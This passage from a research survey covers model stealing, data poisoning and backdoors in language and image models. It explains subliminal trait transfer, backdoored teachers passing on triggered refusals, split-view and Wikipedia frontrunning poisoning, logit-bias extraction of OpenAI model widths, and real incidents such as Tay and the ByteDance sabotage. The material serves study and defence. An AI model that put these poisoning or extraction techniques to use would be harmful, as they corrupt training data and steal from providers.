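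| Defence | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, selective weights | Time to generate answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS lowered accuracy for honest customers by about 5 percentage points. It lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 23 points if the thief weighted all answers equally, but if the thief was selective, the surrogate lost only about 5 points, as much as customers did. Answers also took almost three times as long to generate. The trade-off was better on a harder set of mathematics problems, where ADS lowered the victim's accuracy by less than a point and the selective thief's surrogate scored 13% instead of 15%.

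This thief only reweighted answers it had already collected, so a more resourceful one could do at least as well. But the method requires a way to measure progress, which is easy for mathematics problems with known solutions and harder for legal advice or fiction.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about such a defence means little without a description of the thief. They specify how many queries the thief can send, how many different prompts the thief has, and what the API allows. A thief with more queries than prompts can repeat a question after a bad answer. Some APIs also let customers write the first words of the model's reply. Even a thief with none of these advantages can edit the answers before training. Deleting the repetitive passages that ADS often produces significantly raised the surrogate's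 accuracy. Later reinforcement learning can remove much of the remaining damage, as Javaheri and colleagues found.

### Honeypots

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, keep the provider's answers correct and try to waste the thief's queries. Some copying programs pick out concepts from each answer and ask about them next. For each field, such as medicine, the provider prepares 1,500 questions and answers that are accurate but of little use to a thief, for example on the ancient theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. When a customer's queries look suspicious, the provider adds a sentence to each answer that mentions one of these topics. If the program asks about it, the reply leads to at least three more topics, which lead to others in turn.

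In tests with GPT-4.1 as the victim, the trap reduced the surrogate's agreement with the victim by a modest 6.2% on average, without reducing accuracy for legitimate users. It is less effective against a thief who prepares the questions in advance.

The rule for spotting thieves may also flag honest customers. Each query starts with a suspicion score of 0.20 and gets another 0.15 if it has at least eight tokens. Words such as "explain" raise the score further, and the number of queries in the session can add up to 0.35. The provider starts adding misleading topics when the score exceeds 0.6. If the provider assumes that a thief can send 1,000 queries, anyone who asks questions of eight or more tokens will cross this threshold after about 357 of them in one session, whatever the subject. A thief can delay detection by spreading the queries over several sessions.

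### Backdoors as marks of ownership

A model's owner can plant a backdoor in it to identify stolen copies. In 2018, Adi and co-workers proposed training a classifier to give randomly chosen labels to a secret set of unusual images. If a suspect model gives the same labels, it is probably a copy. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model has about a one in ten chance of matching each label, and about a one in 100 billion billion chance of matching all the labels on 20 images.

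Watermarking a model by training it to give chosen labels to secret images works if the thief has copied the weights. Someone who copies the model through its API will probably never send it the secret images, so the copy can't learn their labels. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) therefore calls for different marks to identify models stolen through an API.

Provenance marks solve this problem by appearing in ordinary answers. Ma and colleagues rewrite the victim's reasoning to hide an association between a trigger and a target in it. A surrogate trained on this text learns the association, so the owner has in effect poisoned the thief's training data and can test for the mark by sending the trigger. Ma and colleagues report that a few queries detected the mark reliably, with almost no false alarms. Xiao also describes a mark that passes into surrogates and resists removal. But the three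 kinds of mark in Liu and colleagues' benchmark often failed to pass into surrogates or to distinguish them from unmarked models.

Even a reliable mark doesn't show who collected the answers. Customers post chatbot answers online, so another developer's model could pick up the mark by training on web pages that contain them.

### False claims of ownership

The one-in-ten calculation assumes that an unrelated model would match the expected labels only by chance. A dishonest accuser can violate this assumption by using adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model. Images that fool one model often fool others too, as in the attack on MetaMind's digit classifier. The accuser can prepare such images on one model, register them as the secret set and use them as false evidence that a competitor's independently trained model is a copy.

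Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, found that false ownership claims always succeeded against ownership tests that follow the usual procedure. They also produced false evidence against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image analysis service. They argue that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that work across models.

Fingerprinting, which looks for distinctive behaviour a model already has instead of planting a mark, has the same weakness. *FIT-Print* (2025) attacked three fingerprinting methods with images prepared in this way. Independent models then appeared about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more so.

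Designers of ownership tests usually focus on stopping a thief from hiding the evidence, so they assume that the accuser chose the test images honestly. An examiner could reduce the risk of a false accusation by trying the same images on several models that nobody suspects of being copies. If those models also match, the images are poor evidence of theft.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

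A surrogate can also inherit a trait that nobody deliberately put into the victim's answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except numbers in a fixed format and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The resulting student model also showed a preference for owls.

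According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study by Cloud and colleagues, students of GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The researchers found the same effect with code and worked solutions to mathematics problems. A student could also pick up a tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

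Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a model outputs one number, and g describes how that number changes with each weight. If the teacher's trait comes from a small weight change d, its output changes by about g·d. A student that imitates this output moves its weights by a multiple of (g·d)g, and the part of that movement along d is proportional to (g·d)². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different weights, its g is different too, so the two factors are no longer the same and their product can be negative.

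Experiments with unrelated models fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between two open models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no clear transfer in either direction for any of the animals. Qwen, for example, chose tigers 8.4% of the time before training and 2.6% after training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred tigers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the Nature version of the original subliminal learning study, says that transfer requires the two models to have the same base model or ones that behave similarly.

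Subliminal learning doesn't always occur, even when the teacher and student models share a starting point. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and, more weakly, in Gemma, but found essentially none in Ministral.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut in fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In their tests, transfer was weak if the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

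The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Before training, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers one small step, not how far the student will move over many ordinary steps. But they suggest that the effect is fragile in open models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation applies there because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

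### Copying a poisoned model

Stealing the weights of a poisoned model also copies its backdoor, but training a copy on the model's answers may not, because the answers may never show the backdoor. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made Qwen and Gemma models refuse requests containing a trigger. They then trained student models on number sequences generated by these teacher models or on the teachers' answers to ordinary requests. Some students trained only on the text, while others learned to match the teacher's full probability distribution at each token.

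The table shows how often each student refused requests that contained the most effective trigger, a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers, Qwen with 1.7 billion weights and Gemma with 4 billion, refused 99% and 100% of these requests, respectively.

| Student | Text, numbers | Text, ordinary answers | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, ordinary answers |
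|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Training on the teacher's text alone passed on almost none of the backdoor. Training on its full token probabilities passed on much more, probably because they show small increases in the chance of a refusal even when the teacher doesn't refuse. Many commercial providers now restrict access to token probabilities to make copying harder, which may also protect thieves from inheriting a backdoor.

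Other hidden properties passed from teacher to student more easily. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated requests. The students' average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. The smallest Qwen student improved only when its teacher had trained on the test, and its gain of five percentage points amounts to just ten of the 198 questions.

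A thief can't rely on text to filter out every backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues tested only small models and one hidden behaviour, and their training data didn't show the teachers' triggered refusals. If the thief's queries contain the trigger, the surrogate will train directly on the malicious answers. This could happen with the company path that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger, if the thief collects queries from people who work at the company. If the poison makes the victim model repeat a false medical claim to everyone, the surrogate can learn the claim from ordinary answers.

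The thief's own queries can be poisoned even if the victim model is clean. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, added images to the set that a student and its teacher would both process. Each image contained a trigger and other changes that made the clean teacher give it the attacker's chosen label. The student learned to associate the trigger with that label, a backdoor the teacher never had. Someone who copies a model using images or questions from the web therefore has to trust whoever posted them as well as the victim.

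## Researchers' tests against systems in use

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the bad data into the training set themselves. To test a system in use, they have to work with the access an outsider could get, at the prices an outsider would pay. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2016 when they copied models from commercial prediction services.

Researchers who test live systems stop before they harm anyone, so they usually run the last steps of an attack on private copies or estimate the result. They also warn the owners before publishing, and the owners often change the system, so a published attack may no longer work in its original form.

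### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets list only web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright or privacy. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, which the list still pairs with the original caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and later users see different content at the same address.

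In 2022, researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. The table shows some of the ten datasets. Its last three rows show datasets that appeared after the researchers first published the attack.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
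|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | – |
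| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | at least 0.01% | – |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | – |

Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also at risk. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers leased six domains from each and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their servers returned a "not found" error for every image request, so nobody received a false image.

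Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. To make the model mistake a particular picture for an apple, they chose 1,000 entries with "apple" in the caption and replaced each image with that picture. They did this for ten pictures and ten labels, using only entries on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They also tried to make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The attack worked on six of the first ten pictures and nine of the second ten, and required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset for each picture. These success rates are rough because they come from a single training run.

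The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack, such as a domain that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC-3M, but its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They also checked several thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

### Checking downloads against a fingerprint

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. The user's software then discards every file whose hash doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes, and the researchers added a check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

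Checking images against their original hashes also rejects those with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A developer who requires a match therefore loses two thirds of the dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional.

The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked these checks. None of the three datasets from 2023 came with hashes, which supports this reply. In February 2026, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US government research programme on backdoors, still described the purchase of expired domains as a risk and called for ways to detect when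 a trusted source has been hijacked.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit stays in any snapshot that has already captured it. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can make the edit shortly beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

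At the time of the study, Wikipedia started an English snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day. The pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next, so an attacker could estimate

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, tᵢ is the time it reaches article i, and t₀′ and tᵢ′ are the same times for the previous snapshot. If the previous snapshot reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after it started, the next one should too. Wikipedia publishes the starting times but not the time for each article, which the researchers inferred from the edits that each snapshot included or missed. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes of the time they later worked out.

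The attacker has to edit an article shortly before the snapshot, because a volunteer may undo an earlier edit before the snapshot captures it. In 18 months of records, about 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had lasted more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined these figures and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would require an edit to every article, and Wikipedia would block the attacker long before then. The figure is more useful as an estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. The estimate is cautious in most respects, because the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the timing and allowed only one attempt per article, although they chose the best timing with hindsight. They made no edits themselves. Their figures describe edits that volunteers noticed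 and reversed, and a subtle falsehood might last longer.

Of 35 Wikipedia editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition. The estimated share of an edition that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can better predict when a given article will be copied. Datasets in other languages also often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

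Wikipedia could process articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections by trusted editors before releasing it. A day's delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness to Carlini and colleagues, who don't report that Wikipedia adopted either measure.

### Posting comments on other people's pages

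Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for language models. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment posted on an ordinary web page would end up in such a dataset.

They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 archived pages. They replaced existing comments with their own text and put the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3. The new text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance for a randomly chosen page is therefore

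0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But most of the failures are pages without comments, so an attacker who posts only where comments already appear would need about 6,300 pages.

Both figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were far longer than Graf and colleagues' comments, which averaged fewer than 40 words. To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, so they didn't measure how many would get past spam filters and moderators. Other developers may also filter their data differently.

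The attacker could not use advertisements to insert text into Common Crawl, because advertising networks load their text after a page opens and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning both models on clean data reduced these figures to 53.6% and 51.3%. Comments can reach a current pipeline's training data, but in this experiment they had little effect on the finished assistant.

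### How answers reveal a language model's width

The closest equivalent for model theft is an attack on the last layer of commercial language models. A language model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers called the hidden state, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

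Consider a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 4, whose last layer turns the hidden state (a, b) into the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b). Three prompts produce these answers:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2, 4) |

The third answer is twice the first minus the second. Every further answer will also be a combination of the first two, because the hidden state has only two numbers. Each answer has four entries, but all the answers lie in a two-dimensional plane, so an attacker who sees only the logits can tell that the width is 2.

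The attacker puts thousands of answers in a table and calculates its singular values, which measure how far the answers spread in each independent direction. In the example, these are about 6.7, 5.5 and 0. Real models round their numbers, which turns the zeros into small positive values, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the sharpest drop came after the 2,047th value.

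The same calculation gives the matrix W, except for an unknown change of coordinates. In the example, the attacker could use the first two answers as the columns of W and get a layer that produces the same logits from hidden states in different coordinates. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow down the possible versions of W. Models usually rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's shape determines W except for rotations and reflections.

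### Tests on OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried out this attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The API didn't return all the logits. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a number B, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. The attacker can use the bias to push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token that was already the likeliest. For each of them,

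zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where z is a logit without the bias, y is a returned log-probability, i is the unlikely token and R is the likeliest one. If B is 20 and token i comes out 5 above R, its original logit was 15 below. Repeating this for other tokens gives all the logits relative to R. Finding the width takes fewer queries than copying the layer, because the attacker needs only slightly more tokens than the width and not the entire vocabulary.

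| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. After the researchers aligned the coordinates, the copied weights for ada and babbage matched the real ones with an average error below 0.001. The researchers deleted the data and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

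The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 131 million weights in LLaMA 7B, or 2% of the total. The attack relies on that layer being linear, so it can't continue to the earlier layers, which are not. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The width is more informative because it gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret.

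### What the providers changed

The team had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, according to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They warned the affected providers that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but not impossible, because an attacker can still find a logit by adjusting the bias until a different token becomes the most likely. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

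Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by 2026 most commercial providers had removed the logit bias and returned only the log-probability of the token the model chose. They showed that even these log-probabilities reveal something about the model's width. Their attack sends strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and Arabic, for which no next token is clearly the most likely. It repeats each prompt up to a million times, keeps the tokens that came up under nearly all the prompts, and analyses their log-probabilities much as in the 2024 attack.

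On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average, with four models exactly right and the worst off by about half or more. Reaching an error of 30% or less took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as an attack with a logit bias. The median budget was about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million. Before the providers' changes, an exact measurement cost a few hundred dollars. Ellis and colleagues also estimated the number of layers and weights from the time a model takes to start answering long prompts. For models with at least 3 billion weights, these estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when the researchers supplied the correct width. They didn't try the timing attack on a commercial service, where other customers' traffic and unknown hardware would affect the timing.

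### Reading a network's design from a chip's emissions

Some companies put their models on chips inside cameras, cars and other products that a buyer can open. A working chip gives off electromagnetic signals that depend on what it is calculating. Attacks that use such physical traces are called side-channel attacks.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, attacked the Edge TPU, a Google chip that runs neural networks on small devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a commercial circuit board, moved a probe across the chip to find the spot with the strongest signal, and recorded the emissions while a network ran. Each layer produced a recognisable stretch of the recording. To identify each layer, they ran layers of known design on the same chip and looked for the one whose signal matched best.

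Each layer has 5,530 possible designs, and its signal also depends on the layers before it, so a library prepared in advance would need more than 30 million recordings for the first two layers alone. Kurian and colleagues instead identified one layer at a time and used each result to prepare the comparisons for the next. This took about three hours per layer, or about a month for the 242-layer network that was the largest they tested.

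The researchers tested their attack on 18 public image-processing networks and recovered an average of 99.91% of the design settings, such as the type and size of each layer. A typical mistake was to report 963 units in a layer that had 965. They did not recover any weights, so a thief would still have to train the network. They also couldn't tell from the signal which earlier layers feed into a "concatenate" layer, which joins two sets of values, and the tests assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. The attacker needs physical access to the device and the ability to run other networks on it. The researchers reported the weakness to Google, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to add protection to existing Edge TPUs.

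Other researchers recovered weights from Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for similar products, in an attack described in *BarraCUDA* (2023). The attacker guesses a weight, predicts the signal it would produce for known inputs, and keeps the guess that best fits recordings of the chip's emissions. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attack took about 15 million recordings over ten days, and the attacker had to know the network's design already. Emissions can also expose users' data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered a network's inputs from the Edge TPU.

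Large language models usually run in data centres, where an outsider can't place a probe on the chip. *Kraken* (2026) reports the first evidence that a language model running on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, gives off informative signals that an antenna can pick up from farther away. The experiment showed only that these signals exist, and recovering the billions of weights in such a model would be much harder.

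## Reported cases of poisoned training data

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could have poisoned public datasets, but they did not do so themselves. To confirm a real case, an investigator would have to show that corrupted data went into a model's training and that the model then behaved differently in public use. None of the cases reported so far clearly meets both conditions. The table starts with those that come closest.

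| Case | Did someone corrupt training data? | Did a model in use change as a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot (2016) | Users fed it abuse, but it may not have learned from it | Its posts became abusive, for disputed reasons |
| False reports to Gmail's spam filter (2017–18) | Google saw at least four large attempts | Not reported |
| Sabotage at ByteDance (2024) | Former colleagues allege it, and the accused denies poisoning | No, according to ByteDance |
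| Nightshade, a tool for artists (since 2024) | Probably, on an unknown scale | Shown only in experiments |
| Poison Fountain, a protest project (2026) | Unknown | Not reported |
| Pravda websites and false Reddit posts (2025–26) | Unknown | Answers changed, probably through search |

### Tay and Gmail

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American and was meant to learn from its conversations. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began to post similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts, and said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability.

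Many of the worst posts by Tay, which is often cited as an example of data poisoning, came from users telling it to "repeat after me". Repeating a phrase would not by itself change the model. PCWorld reported at the time that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, and that Microsoft's Peter Lee had not said how the attack worked.

Some offensive replies involved no such command. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. It could have learned this from users that day or from text it trained on before its release. A Washington Post journalist suspected that Microsoft's staff were also influencing the replies, because Tay sent several people almost identical criticism of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Microsoft could settle the question by comparing the model at the beginning and end of those 16 hours, but has never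 published such a comparison.

There is better evidence that spammers try to poison filters. Gmail users can mark a message in their spam folder as not spam, and spammers can do the same with their own emails. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google, where he worked on preventing abuse, saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

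Bursztein gives a first-hand account of attackers' attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, but doesn't say whether any of them changed what the filter let through. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had made SpamBayes, a much smaller filter, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Controlling 1% of Gmail's would take far more messages, and Google doesn't have to give every report the same weight. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, running a new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic, and launching the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known messages. A company that does all this would probably notice a successful attack, so perhaps there was none to report. Google may also have preferred not to tell spammers what worked.

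### Sabotage at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with colleagues' training runs. The story spread two months later on social media, where some posts alleged up to $10 million in damage (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance called the rumours greatly exaggerated. It said the interference had affected only one team's internal research, not the company's products or main language models (杨, 2026).

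The former intern, Keyu Tian, gave his account in a podcast in October 2026. He admits stopping a colleague's programs but denies that this was poisoning. He says that another intern had been shutting down other people's jobs and that their manager didn't intervene. Tian says he had GPT write a program that made that intern's jobs stop or freeze, and that he used it by hand about five times over ten days.

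Several former colleagues responded with a long report that describes sabotage from March to the end of July 2024. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) looked into the report's three named signatories and found that two were joint first authors of one of the affected projects (*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). This is evidence that former colleagues wrote the report, but it does not confirm each of the report's claims.

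Only part of the report concerns data, and it involves LlamaGen, a project that trained an image generator on pictures and their captions. To save time, the team used a language model, flan-t5-xxl, to convert the captions into lists of numbers in advance and stored these on a shared server, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026). The former colleagues say that someone altered the weights of flan-t5-xxl in a shared folder, and that training recovered once the project's author downloaded a fresh copy. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) relays this claim and stresses that it comes from one side. If the claim is true, the image generator trained on corrupted descriptions, which amounts to data poisoning even though nobody changed the pictures or captions.

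The other allegations concern the training code. Goku, a video generation project, had sudden jumps in its loss and unexplained crashes. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle looked for the cause, which could have been faulty hardware, bad data or an ordinary bug. On 30 July, a team member noticed that PyTorch, the software library that ran the training, had been altered on one machine. According to the report, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. The next day, the team found scripts in Tian's folder that could apparently push the model's weights in the wrong direction, occasionally freeze communication between processors and disguise when a file had changed.

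A court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. Tian accepts the award, but ByteDance appealed. As of mid-October 2026, the case was still pending and Tian had not responded to the new allegations. The reported outcome doesn't show which account of the technical details the court believed.

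Interference with training is better established in this case than in any other because the accused admits some of it. But corruption of the data remains an allegation, and there is no sign that it reached a model in public use.

### How Nightshade changes what a word means

Artists who object to AI companies training on their work can alter their pictures before posting them. Shawn Shan and co-workers at the University of Chicago described Nightshade in 2023 and released it as a free program in January 2024. It targets image generators, which learn from captioned pictures what each word should look like. To make a generator confuse dogs with cats, the program does the following:

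1. It takes a picture of a dog whose caption clearly describes a dog.
2. It has an existing image generator draw a typical cat, called the anchor.
3. It changes the dog's pixels slightly until an image encoder, the part of a generator that turns pictures into features, gives the dog nearly the same features as the cat.

This is the same kind of feature collision that Shafahi and colleagues used against image classifiers. The picture still looks like a dog to people, but a generator trained on it gets the word "dog" paired with the features of a cat. After enough such examples, it draws something like a cat when a user asks for a dog.

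This takes few pictures because the poisoned ones only have to counteract other pictures of the same subject. A dataset may contain hundreds of millions of images, but any one subject appears in a small fraction of them. Making the anchors with an image generator also helps, because they are all typical cats and so the poisoned pictures push the model in a consistent direction.

In Shan and co-workers' experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt the pictures of a given subject produced by SDXL, a widely used open image generator. Attacks that only gave pictures the wrong captions needed several hundred images or more. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky" too. However, the researchers added the poison while training an existing SDXL model further, so their results don't show how many images would be needed when a company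 trains a commercial generator from scratch on its own filtered data.

Developers can also clean the images. In 2025, Foerster and co-workers presented LightShed, a network that learns from examples what kind of pattern Nightshade adds to a picture. It detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could subtract the estimated pattern to make them usable for training again. An artist can't update a picture that a company has already downloaded, so a new version of Nightshade would protect only new uploads.

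Nightshade has had a measured effect on models trained in the laboratory, but there appears to be no public evidence that it has changed a commercial generator. A developer could at least use LightShed or a similar detector to count the poisoned pictures in a training set and publish the result.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, aims to damage language models in general. It gives website owners links to poisoned text, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web text) to find. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the text is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers promise a "practically endless stream" of it. An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but this is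 unconfirmed.

Landymore gives no measured effect on a trained model and notes that AI companies may be able to filter the material out. The laboratory threshold of 250 documents, which Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, cites as a reason for companies to worry, doesn't help to estimate the effect. It comes from backdoors with a rare trigger, while Poison Fountain is supposed to make models worse at programming in general, so the poison's share of the data probably matters more. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, a share of 0.1% would be

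0.001 × 11,000,000,000,000 = 11 billion tokens

An endless stream could supply that much text, but crawlers would have to collect it and the developer would have to keep it. Developers often remove near-duplicates, and they can test some code by running it. Ordinary web pages already contain plenty of buggy code, so models have long had to learn from a mix of good and bad examples.

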